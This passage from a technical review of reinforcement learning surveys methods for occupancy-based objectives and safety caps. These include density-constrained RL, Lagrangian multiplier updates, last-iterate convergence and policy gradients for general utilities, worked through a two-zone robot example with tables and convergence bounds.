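The game version can learn from one agent's experience, without a simulator that can restart it in any state. The theory requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state for at least a fixed share of its steps. A softmax policy meets this requirement in theory, but barely in practice at low temperatures. In the two-state example, Angiuli and colleagues use a temperature of 0.002, and the worse action's expected cost is 0.49 higher. Once the Q-values are accurate, the agent picks that action with a probability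 of about $10^{-106}$. In their test along one trajectory, the learned costs in state 0 were 9.84 for staying and 10.05 for moving, compared with true values of 9.91 and 10.40. The ranking and the occupancy were right, but the error was larger for moving, which the agent had nearly stopped trying. A designer can add deliberate exploration, but then the occupancy estimate will include the exploratory visits.

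*Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (Fouque, Laurière and Zhang, 2025) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. One neural network, the actor, represents the policy, and another, the critic, estimates values. In the game version, a single trajectory trains both networks and supplies the occupancy estimate, which is stored as a weighted list of past states.

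In the control version, Fouque and colleagues divide the states and actions into intervals and give each combination, or bin, its own trajectory, occupancy estimate and critic. One further trajectory trains the actor, so 20 state intervals and 10 action intervals require 200 critics and 201 trajectories. In a two-dimensional test, the bins gave a significantly better estimate of the long-run distribution than an earlier version without them, which supports using separate estimates. But the test problems were linear-quadratic, like the benchmark above, and such problems have deterministic optima, so the results don't show how the method would perform when the best policy has to randomise.

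Other recent work studies how quickly coupled updates converge. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, assumes that the fast update is a contraction for each fixed $y$, and that the slow update is a contraction once the fast one has settled. With step sizes proportional to $1/k^a$ and $1/k$, the mean squared error then falls as $1/k^a$ for any $a$ between 0.5 and 1. The previous best rate was $1/k^{2/3}$, at which reducing the squared error 100-fold takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with little more than 100 times as many at the new rate when $a$ is close to 1.

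Chandak's result doesn't apply directly to Q-learning because it measures distances with the Euclidean norm. A Bellman update shrinks the largest error in the table by a factor of $\gamma$, but it can increase the Euclidean distance between two tables, by a factor of 1.27 in the robot's four-entry table with $\gamma = 0.9$. *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions* (2025) is a closer match because it covers other norms and the correlated noise of a single trajectory. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) relaxes the requirement on the slow update, which only has to avoid increasing distances. These results concern the speed of convergence to a rest point, so for an agent with a frozen penalty and one occupancy estimate, they would only bound how quickly it reaches the wrong share.

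For long-run averages without discounting, the 2026 method of Akbaş and colleagues returns to separate rounds. In each round, it draws fresh simulator samples for every state-action pair, first to estimate the Q-values and then to estimate the transition probabilities. With 1,000 samples per pair for each estimate, the two-zone robot would need 8,000 simulator calls per round. The method is proven to converge to the game's equilibrium under the strong smoothing conditions described earlier. However, a robot that can learn only from its own continuous run can't use this method.

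## How are fixed limits on occupancy enforced?

Safety requirements are often stated as limits. For example, a robot may spend at most a quarter of its time on a crowded street, or at most 1% in each of fifty hazardous places. A penalty such as $2m^2$ produces the right share only if the designer tunes it correctly. With a limit, the designer states the share directly, and the algorithm must find the penalty per visit that produces it.

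### Turning limits into prices

The time spent in a state is the sum of $d(s,a)$ over actions, so a cap on it is linear in the occupancy. The result is a constrained MDP with a cost of 1 for each step in the capped state. Let $\kappa_j$ be the cap on state $s_j$. The standard method gives each cap a multiplier $\lambda_j \ge 0$, which acts as a price, and forms the Lagrangian

$$L(d,\lambda) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \sum_j \lambda_j\,\big(d(s_j) - \kappa_j\big)$$

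While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms $\lambda_j\kappa_j$ are constants, and the agent faces an ordinary problem in which each step in $s_j$ earns its reward minus $\lambda_j$. The Bellman equation holds, so Q-learning can find a best response. The dependence on the policy has moved into the multipliers, which the algorithm adjusts between rounds:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \alpha\,(d(s_j)-\kappa_j)\big)$$

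The price rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while it stays below.

Suppose the two-zone robot receives a reward of 1 per step in B, with no penalty but a cap of $1/4$ on $m$, its share of time there. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cap, its net reward in B is $1-\lambda$. It should always choose B if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always choose A if $\lambda$ is above 1, so the correct multiplier is 1. The penalty $2m^2$ gives the same value at its optimum, where its derivative $4m$ equals 1. But the derivative depends on the current share, while the multiplier accumulates past violations and can therefore stay at 1 when the current violation is zero.

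A suitable penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier) exists if some policy stays strictly within the limits, which is called Slater's condition. With a single cap, the weight is at most the reward lost by switching from the best permitted policy to the strictly safe one, divided by how far the safe policy stays below the cap. A robot that stays in A loses $1/4$ in reward and stays $1/4$ below the cap, so the weight is at most 1. If even the safest policy barely meets the cap, the weight can be very large.

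The best permitted policy normally uses the whole allowance. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for any single cost limit that rules out every unconstrained optimum. If a policy left some allowance unused, mixing a little of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy into its own would raise the reward without breaking the limit. The best permitted policy therefore has no safety margin, and a designer who wants one must tighten the limit.

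### Density-constrained reinforcement learning

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put a lower and an upper limit on the density of every state. Density here is discounted occupancy without the factor $1-\gamma$, so a cap of $1/4$ becomes 2.5 when $\gamma=0.9$. An upper limit adds a charge $\sigma_+(s)$ and a lower limit adds a subsidy $\sigma_-(s)$, which changes the reward to

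$$r(s,a) + \sigma_-(s) - \sigma_+(s)$$

The method relies on a duality between densities and Q-functions. If we give each flow constraint its own multiplier, collect the terms that multiply each density $\rho(s,a)$ and set their sum to zero, we get the Bellman equation for the current policy's Q-function, so the Q-values are the multipliers of the flow constraints. The density and Q-function versions of the problem have the same solution, provided that the policy meets every limit and that a penalty or bonus is positive only where the density is exactly at its limit. For upper limits, we can show this by comparing such a policy with any other permitted one. The other policy incurs no more in penalties, because penalties apply only where the first policy is already at the limit, which the other can't exceed. Its return after penalties is also no higher, so its reward before penalties can't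 be higher.

The algorithm alternates between the two versions:

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes.
2. Estimate the densities. A visit at step $t$ adds $\gamma^t/N$ to the density of the visited state.
3. Raise or lower each state's charge and subsidy according to how far its density is from the limits.
4. Train the policy on the adjusted reward with any standard RL method.
5. Stop when every limit holds and every positive charge or subsidy belongs to a limit that the policy meets exactly.

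In continuous spaces, Qin and colleagues smooth the visits with a kernel and interpolate the multipliers between sampled states. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* calls reliable occupancy estimation the main bottleneck in such spaces, and fits the occupancy by maximum likelihood instead.

Qin and colleagues argue that methods based on cost functions would need a separate value function for every limited state. In a finite problem, though, each density limit is an ordinary constrained-MDP limit, so the advantage of their method is practical. It uses one density estimate to update every multiplier and one Q-function to cover all the penalties.

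Qin and colleagues also prove that if the policy in each training round is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, the multipliers converge to within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu}$ of a correct set, where $\nu$ is the minimum curvature (strong convexity) of the negated objective. Expected reward is linear in the density, so $\nu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. They suggest adding a strongly convex term, but if that term is a nonlinear function of the density, the training step is no longer an ordinary RL problem and the Bellman recursion fails again. The theorem also bounds only the error in the multipliers, not how much the final policy violates a limit.

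### How well did it work?

In their largest experiment, Qin and colleagues routed electric vehicles through Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. Each vehicle had to reach its goal without running low on energy, while the density of vehicles at each station had to stay below a cap. These requirements conflict because longer charging makes stations more crowded. The researchers pooled 2,000 episodes to represent a fleet of 2,000 vehicles, and compared their method with three established constrained RL algorithms over ten trials. All four methods met the energy requirement, but only their method kept within the station caps, and it also earned the highest reward.

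One experiment compared the multiplier update with a cross-entropy search on a delivery problem. Vans had to visit each service point often enough on their way to a shipping centre, and the score was the distance travelled. The cross-entropy search samples many sets of multipliers, keeps those that come closest to meeting the limits, and samples again around them.

| Service points | Minimum density | Time with multiplier updates | Time with search | Distance with updates | Distance with search |
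|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 s | 164 s | 2.91 | 3.85 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4.0 s | 527 s | 6.16 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.5 s | 162 s | 10.23 | 10.26 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 154 s | none found in 600 s | 14.06 | – |

The updates are much faster because each point's own shortfall determines how its subsidy should change, while the search evaluates each set of multipliers only as a whole. But the search is a weak baseline. RCPO, an existing method that also learns multipliers but applies them to designed costs, is a fairer comparison. In a simulated Mars rover task with one dangerous area, RCPO and the density method both met the limit and used similar amounts of energy. In theory, this is expected because a single density limit is a single cost limit. The experiments therefore support the density method mainly for problems with many separate limits.

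### Limits that are not linear

Some requirements don't fit this scheme. For example, the rule "If the robot spends more than 10% of its time in B, it must spend at least 20% at the charging station" allows two regions of occupancies whose union is not convex. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the density method had no built-in way to express such conditional limits. The paper could include the method as a baseline only by splitting each rule in two and either forbidding the condition or always enforcing the consequence.

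Limits on risk can also be nonlinear in the occupancy. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study limits on measures such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes. For a per-step cost $c$, it equals

$$\min_t\Big\{t + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\max\big(c(s,a)-t,\,0\big)\Big\}$$

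The expression in braces is linear in $d$ once $t$ is fixed, so fixing the multipliers as well gives the agent an ordinary RL problem again. For example, if the robot's cost is 1 in B and 0 in A, limiting the average over its worst half of steps to $1/2$ is the same as the cap $m \le 1/4$. In general, the algorithm also has to search over $t$, and Lee and colleagues' equivalence result requires Slater's condition to hold throughout a region around the best $t$.

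### Only the average meets the cap

Even a single linear cap causes problems for a greedy learner. Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 0 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.6. Each round in B then raises the multiplier by 0.45, and each round in A lowers it by 0.15.

| Round | Price | Share of time in B | Average share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
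| 4 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.50 |

From round 4 on, the robot repeats three rounds in A and one in B. B's average share converges to $1/4$, but the latest policy, or last iterate, never converges. Every fourth policy uses four times the permitted share. The density method would never meet its stopping test here. Even at a penalty of exactly 1, the two actions would only tie.

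After $n$ rounds, the total excess over the cap equals the current Lagrange multiplier divided by the step size $\alpha$, so the average excess is at most $2.25/n$. It takes 225 rounds to guarantee that the average exceeds the cap by at most 0.01. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policies still alternate between all A and all B.

An average-iterate guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies produced so far. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the designer therefore has to store every policy, and that the limit holds only on average over the random draw of which one to run. For the robot, this draw is the weighted coin toss again. Converting the averaged occupancy into one policy avoids the draw but requires a good estimate of that occupancy.

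### Values and occupancy as two players

The primal-dual method that Zhang and colleagues propose for caution penalties also has an average-iterate guarantee. It keeps a table of occupancies $d$ and a table of values $v$, and treats them as opponents in a game:

$$\max_d\,\min_v\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)v(s) + \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')-v(s)\Big] - c\,\rho(d)$$

The occupancy player may choose any shares that add up to 1, even ones that no policy could produce. If it assigns more time to a state than the arrivals there can supply, the value player raises $v$ for that state, which lowers the occupancy player's payoff for time there. At the solution, the flow constraints hold and the values are their multipliers. With a caution penalty, these values are no longer the usual expected returns.

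In each round, the algorithm draws a state and action from the current occupancy, mixed with a little uniform exploration, and simulates one step to get the next state and reward. It then slightly corrects the values and multiplies the occupancies by exponential factors, which include the gradient of the caution penalty rather than its frozen value. After the last round, it outputs the average of all the occupancy tables, from which the designer can compute a policy.

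With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ in the total discounted objective is on the order of

$$\frac{SA\,\log(SA)\,(1+2c\sigma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the size of any entry in the penalty's gradient. The dependence on $SA$ is nearly linear, as in the best methods for ordinary RL. The other factors can be large. For the robot with its penalty of $2m^2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01 per step, the formula gives about 450 million samples, leaving out a constant factor.

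The averaged occupancy may also violate the flow constraints slightly, in which case the resulting policy will not have exactly that occupancy. The theorem guarantees that this discrepancy is small, but it does not cover the log barrier, because the barrier's gradient is unbounded near the limit. This gap is serious for a designer who wants a hard limit, since the log barrier was the caution penalty meant to enforce one.

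The method needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. A robot on a real street can't jump to an arbitrary place to collect the next sample, and some samples would be in dangerous places. In Zhang and colleagues' grid experiments, described earlier, the divergence penalty reduced visits to the region both during and after training, but neither experiment imposed a hard limit.

### How can the last policy converge?

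The robot's share jumps because its best response jumps, so the remedy is again to smooth the response. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for random action choices, which preserves a Bellman recursion. At temperature $\tau$, the robot then chooses B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and the same $\alpha$ as before, the robot's share of time in B over the first six rounds is 1.00, 1.00, 0.74, 0.13, 0.24 and 0.25, and it stays at 0.25. Smoothing biased the fixed point of the freeze-and-update loop, but here the multiplier settles at 1.11 instead of 1, which offsets the bias, so the robot still meets the cap. In larger problems, the bonus reduces reward by some amount. A lower temperature makes this loss smaller but requires smaller multiplier steps. With $\tau = 0.01$, for instance, the robot's share settles only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.11.

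The scheme above still solves an RL problem in every round. Constrained actor-critic methods avoid this by updating the critic fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. By the two-timescale argument from the previous section, the policy can then adapt to each value of the multiplier before it changes much. A slow multiplier is not enough without smoothing, because an unsmoothed best response still jumps however slowly the multiplier crosses 1.

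Lu and colleagues prove that one policy update per multiplier step can be enough. With a smoothed objective, a small change in the multiplier changes the best policy only slightly. Each policy update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so the policy stays close to the best one as the multiplier changes. They also shrink the multiplier a little towards zero at each step, which speeds up convergence. The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed for an error of $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

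| Policy updates per multiplier step | Evaluations | Extra work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to nearly solve each problem | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| One, from any starting policy | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 times |
| One, from a well-trained starting policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |
| Two, from a well-trained starting policy | $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$ | 7 times |

Unlike most earlier last-iterate results, these results do not require the agent to have some chance of starting in every state. The rate of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ is the best known for a method that alternates single updates without this assumption. An earlier method for fixed-length episodes also avoided the assumption, but it needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ evaluations.

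Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem almost identical to the robot's. One of two actions earns a reward of 1, and the agent must take the other at least 70% of the time. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating for 1,000 rounds, while theirs converged. Their method also converged fastest, and without oscillating, on two small grid tasks with 21 and 25 states. They have not yet tried it on large control problems.

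The guarantee still allows a violation of order $\varepsilon$. In the robot example, suppose each step shrinks the multiplier by $\alpha \times 0.01$ times its value. The multiplier can then hold steady near 1 only if the robot exceeds the cap by about 0.01, so its share settles at 0.26 instead of 0.25. A designer can correct for this by setting the cap at 0.24.

Fan and colleagues enforce the limit without learning a multiplier. Their method changes the policy in the direction that raises reward while leaving the cost unchanged, and adds a correction that moves the cost towards the limit, whether it is above or below. With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the violation converges to zero. In a simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than the alternatives and stayed closer to the limit.

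### Violations during training

A method that converges to a safe policy can still break the limit many times before it converges. The greedy robot spends its first three rounds entirely in B because the penalty for time in B starts at 0. If the penalty starts at 3 instead, the robot stays in A for 14 rounds, then spends the next one entirely in B. Qin and colleagues report occasional violations early in training and leave preventing them to future work.

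What "zero violation" means therefore depends on which policies it covers. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, guarantee it, with high probability, for the mixture that their algorithm returns. The agent learns from its own episodes of $H$ steps, without a simulator. If small violations are acceptable, it needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. For zero violation it needs about

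$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes, where $\zeta$ is the unused allowance of the safest policy. The algorithm tightens the limit slightly to absorb estimation errors, and the smaller the allowance, the more accurate the estimates must be.

If a robot has 100 steps and a cap of 25 visits to B, staying in A leaves all 25 visits unused, so the stricter guarantee takes about $(100/25)^2 = 16$ times as many episodes, again ignoring constants. With a cap of one visit, it takes about 10,000 times as many. Liu and colleagues' measure also allows safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. A robot that spends three whole episodes in A for each one in B would average 25 visits per episode and meet the cap exactly.

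*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, gives a stronger guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning meets the limits. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward, to encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of cost. If the robot's estimate of its share of time in B could be wrong by 0.1, it can plan for a share of at most 0.15. With 100 times as much data, the possible error might fall to 0.01, and the robot could plan for 0.24. After $T$ episodes, the algorithm returns a single policy based on the averaged occupancy, and its loss relative to the best safe policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

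This requires the designer to supply a policy that is strictly within the limits, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car, together with the policy's costs. If the costs are unknown, the agent can estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If no safe policy is known, the agent must first find one, and the guarantee weakens from no violations to a total violation that does not grow with the number of episodes.

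Even the stronger guarantee limits only each policy's expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the cap.

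## Can policy-gradient methods do without the recursion?

Most of the methods so far solve an ordinary RL problem in every round, so they still rely on the Bellman optimality equation for that round's fixed reward. Policy-gradient methods never use that equation. They write the policy as a function of adjustable parameters $\theta$ and repeatedly change these in the direction that raises the objective fastest. If the objective is concave in the occupancy and the policy is a table of action probabilities, this leads to the best policy. Much less is certain with neural networks and sampled data.

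### The gradient comes from the chain rule

Let $d_\theta$ be the occupancy of the policy with parameters $\theta$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a)$$

For a fixed reward table $r$, the return is $\sum r(s,a)\,d_\theta(s,a)$ and its gradient is $\sum r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a)$. This equals the gradient of $F$ if $r$ is the gradient reward at the current occupancy. The gradient of $F$ is therefore the ordinary policy gradient with that reward held fixed. The gradient reward does change with $\theta$, but the chain rule has no extra term for the change.

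The standard policy gradient theorem then gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the current policy's Q-function for the gradient reward. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves this by following the effect of a single change. Taking action $a$ more often in state $s$ matters in proportion to the time the agent spends in $s$, and it alters the visits to everything the agent can reach afterwards. Weighting those later visits by the gradient reward and adding them up gives $Q(s,a)$.

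Policy-gradient methods use Q-values only to evaluate the current policy, which works for any fixed table of rewards. After each step, the agent recomputes the occupancy, the gradient reward and the values, and it never needs the value of acting optimally later.

Suppose the two-zone robot has one parameter, $m$, the probability that it chooses B from either zone. The advantage of choosing B over A then equals the gradient reward, so the gradient is $1-4m$. The robot starts from the worst policy and uses a step size of 0.1.

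| Step | Share of time in B | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −1.80 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −1.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.65 | 0.07 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to $1/4$. The robot ends up with a single randomised policy instead of jumping between extremes, so no averaging is needed. With the frozen reward $1-2m$, the same procedure would end at $1/2$.

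The sample-based algorithm in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* does not quite follow the theorem. Its Q-update uses the best next action instead of the action the policy would take. Its occupancy update is also wrong, because it moves the estimate for each state towards that state's starting probability plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the *next* state, whereas occupancy comes from *previous* states. If the robot starts in A and chooses B a quarter of the time, with $\gamma=0.9$, its true discounted share in B is 0.225, but the update converges to 0.675. The estimated shares of the two zones then add up to 1.45 instead of 1.

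### A gradient from returns alone

The chain rule requires the derivative of $F$ at the current occupancy, which the agent has to estimate. In their paper on variational policy gradients, Zhang and colleagues point out that estimates of distributions over large spaces converge very slowly. Their alternative uses the Fenchel conjugate again, this time to write a concave objective as the lowest of many linear ones:

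$$F(d) = \min_z\big[\langle z,d\rangle - F^*(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a table of rewards and $\langle z,d_\theta\rangle$ is the return $J(\theta;z)$ under that table. An agent can estimate this return, and its ordinary policy gradient, from sampled runs for any $z$. The variational policy gradient theorem combines them:

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta) = \lim_{\delta\to0^+}\ \arg\max_x\ \min_z\Big[J(\theta;z) + \delta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta;z)^\top x - F^*(z) - \frac{\delta}{2}\|x\|^2\Big]$$

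The vector $x$ is a proposed direction for updating the parameters. The first two terms approximate the return under $z$ after a small step $\delta$ in that direction, so their minimum over $z$ approximates $F$ after the step. The last term penalises long vectors. The step changes $F$ by about $\delta\,\nabla F^\top x$, and this change minus the penalty is largest when $x$ equals the gradient.

For the robot at $m=1$, the only unknown in $z$ is a price $p$ per step in B, and the problem becomes

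$$\max_x\ \min_p\Big[(1-p)(1+\delta x) + \frac{p^2}{8} - \frac{\delta}{2}x^2\Big]$$

The solution is $x=-3/(1+4\delta)$. This is −2.14 for $\delta=0.1$ and −2.88 for $\delta=0.01$, and it approaches the true gradient of −3 as $\delta$ shrinks.

For a smooth objective, the error of the gradient estimated from $n$ sampled episodes is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small frozen-lake grid, where the direction of the estimated gradient came to match the true one almost exactly. They then added a log barrier against costly cells. An agent without the barrier collected the most reward and hit the most obstacles, and heavier penalty weights reduced both the reward and the number of hits.

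The method never explicitly estimates the occupancy, but it does so implicitly, because each sampled return is the inner product of $z$ with the agent's visit counts. If $z$ has a separate entry for every state and action, the exact solution of the sampled problem is the chain-rule gradient with the counts in place of the occupancy. Later work has mostly used the chain rule directly.

### Why gradient ascent can reach the best policy

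Even if $F$ is concave in the occupancy, it is usually not concave in the policy, so gradient ascent can get stuck. The problem becomes convex when written in the occupancy, a property called hidden convexity. This property prevents gradient ascent from getting stuck if every achievable occupancy comes from exactly one setting of the parameters and nearby occupancies come from nearby settings.

If the current policy is not optimal, moving its occupancy a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the best one closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in score, because $F$ is concave. The parameters have to move by at most $\alpha\ell D$, where $\ell$ limits how fast the parameters change with the occupancy and $D$ is the largest distance between two occupancies. The score therefore rises at least in proportion to the distance the parameters move, so the gradient cannot be zero. Fatkhullin,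 He and Hu (2024) give a short general proof in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* that every stationary point of such a problem is a global optimum.

The same imaginary move gives a rate of convergence. Let $L$ limit how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. A gradient step of size $1/L$ then satisfies

$$\text{gap}_{k+1} \le (1-\alpha)\,\text{gap}_k + L\,\ell^2 D^2\alpha^2$$

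for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the bound for Frank–Wolfe, but the agent never computes a best response or a mixture, which appear only in the proof. With the best choice of $\alpha$ at each step, Zhang and colleagues obtain

$$\text{gap}_k \le \frac{4L\,\ell^2D^2}{k+1}$$

If $F$ is also strongly concave with constant $\mu$, every step removes at least a fraction $1/(1+L\ell^2/\mu)$ of the gap, so convergence is geometric. For the one-parameter robot, $L=\mu=4$ and $\ell=1$, so by this bound each step at least halves the gap. A step size of $1/4$ takes the robot from $m=1$ to the optimum in one step.

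Strong concavity requires the objective to curve in every direction the occupancy can move. If the robot can use different probabilities in the two zones, infinitely many occupancies have $m=1/4$ and the same score, so only the slower rate applies. A penalty on a few dangerous states usually leaves the objective flat in many directions.

For a table of action probabilities, the assumptions hold if the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Without this condition, a policy-gradient method can get stuck at a poor policy even with an ordinary reward. Suppose the robot always starts in A, entering B gives a reward of −2, and each further step in B gives 1. If the robot's policy is to leave B immediately, entering B lowers its score. But if it never enters B, the gradient for its actions there is zero, so it never learns to stay. Its score remains 0, although with $\gamma=0.9$ it would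 score 7 by entering B and staying.

A small chance of starting in B removes the trap, but learning may be slow. The bound for the tabular case grows with the square of the largest ratio between the share of time the best policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. If the best policy spends a quarter of its time in a state where only 1% of runs begin, that ratio is 25 and its square is 625.

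Hidden convexity also does not guarantee fast convergence in general. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a hidden-convex function with a single minimum. From a certain starting point, any descent method needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to reduce this function by 75%.

### Which assumptions fail for neural networks?

The softmax, which most neural-network policies use to turn scores into probabilities, causes problems. Adding the same number to every score leaves the policy unchanged, so the map from scores to occupancies has no inverse. We can fix the score for A at 0 and let $\theta$ be the score for B, so that $m = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient is then $m(1-m)(1-4m)$, which vanishes as $m$ approaches 1. A robot that starts at $m=0.99$ with a step size of 0.1 needs about 370 steps to reach 0.70, compared with one step when $m$ itself was the parameter.

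In the tabular case, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* restores the assumptions by fixing one action's score in each state and bounding the others. The bound needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, so the restriction is very mild.

Swapping two hidden units in a network leaves its output unchanged, so many sets of weights give the same policy. A network of limited size may also be unable to represent the policy whose occupancy lies halfway between two others, so its achievable occupancies may not form a convex set. Some proofs therefore require a one-to-one map only near each setting of the parameters, and require that it be possible to move slightly towards the optimum from there. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses this weaker condition but still calls it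 strong. The condition holds for tabular policies, and the paper describes relaxing it further as delicate.

Milosevic and Scherf are less concerned, because deep RL finds only local optima even with ordinary rewards. Common actor-critic methods such as PPO maximise an estimated improvement minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. With the gradient reward, each such update is approximately a mirror descent step on the occupancies.

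The usual penalty on policy changes measures changes in action probabilities, but the gradient reward goes out of date when the *occupancy* changes. Suppose the robot crosses from either zone with probability 0.001, so that $m=0.5$. If it raises the probability of crossing from A to 0.003, its policy has hardly changed, but $m$ is now 0.75. Milosevic and Scherf therefore use a distance measure that reflects the occupancy. In a 5-by-5 grid where two policies had to behave differently while staying close to a reference, their method came close to the optimum and did better than an ordinary policy gradient with multipliers. This is a single illustrative problem, so it gives little evidence about larger ones.

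Convexity can disappear even without a network. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether leaving B always works or works only half the time, and wants one policy for both cases. If the robot's long-run share of time in B is $m$ in the first case, it is $2m/(1+m)$ in the second. Staying in A gives the pair $(0,0)$ and staying in B gives $(1,1)$, but no policy based on the current zone alone gives the midpoint $(½,½)$. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) identifies this as the reason global convergence fails when a designer averages over several possible environments. The guarantee returns in the limit, as data accumulates and uncertainty about the environment disappears.

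### Sampled gradients are biased

In ordinary RL, an agent can estimate the policy gradient without bias from a few runs. A nonlinear penalty makes this harder, because the agent also has to estimate the reward.

Suppose the robot takes $n$ steps, choosing B with probability $m$ each time. It uses the observed share $\hat m$ to calculate the gradient reward $1-4\hat m$, and then uses the same steps for the standard gradient estimate. In batches where B happens to come up often, the reward for B is also unusually low. The average estimate is

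$$1-4m-\frac{4(1-m)}{n}$$

With batches of 10 steps, the robot settles at $m=0.17$ instead of 0.25. With 100 steps, it settles at 0.24.

Estimating the reward from a separate batch removes this error, but only because the robot's gradient reward is linear in $m$. A log barrier's gradient is nonlinear in $m$, so the error remains even with a separate batch. With the barrier used earlier, the charge per step in B is $0.05/(0.3-m)$, which is 1 at $m=0.25$. If the estimate of $m$ is equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.28, the charge averages 1.56. An estimate above 0.3 would make the barrier undefined.

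Many fast convergence rates do not take this bias into account. For hidden-convex problems, the method of Fatkhullin and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ sampled gradients to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, or $1/\varepsilon$ with strong convexity, but they assume the gradients are unbiased. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) treats general utilities directly. Its method reduces the noise in the gradient estimates and truncates the gradient, which removes the need for an uncheckable assumption made in earlier work. Given hidden convexity and a sufficiently flexible policy, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

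### Estimating occupancy when there are too many states to count

Counting visits works only if the agent returns to the same states often enough. Ordinary RL handles large problems by training a network to predict values. This training relies on the fact that a state's value depends on the next state, which the agent observes. A state's occupancy depends on all the states from which the agent might have arrived, so the same method is hard to apply.

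Barakat, Fatkhullin and He proposed a linear model of the occupancy in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), which they fitted by least squares. The fit weights each state by the probability of starting there. If a robot always starts in the same place, the method therefore fits the occupancy only at that place. Barakat and colleagues criticise this in their 2025 paper and use maximum likelihood instead. Their method repeats four steps:

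1. Run the current policy and collect states that follow its discounted occupancy. One way is to stop each run with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and keep the last state.
2. Fit a probability model, such as a neural network with a softmax output, so that it gives these states the highest possible likelihood.
3. Multiply the modelled share of each state by the policy's action probabilities, and compute the gradient reward from the result.
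4. Take an ordinary policy-gradient step with this reward.

The agent needs the gradient reward only for the states and actions it visits, so it never has to store a full table. If the model has $k$ parameters and can represent the true occupancy, about $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to keep the total error across all states and actions to at most $\varepsilon$. The number of states does not appear in this bound.

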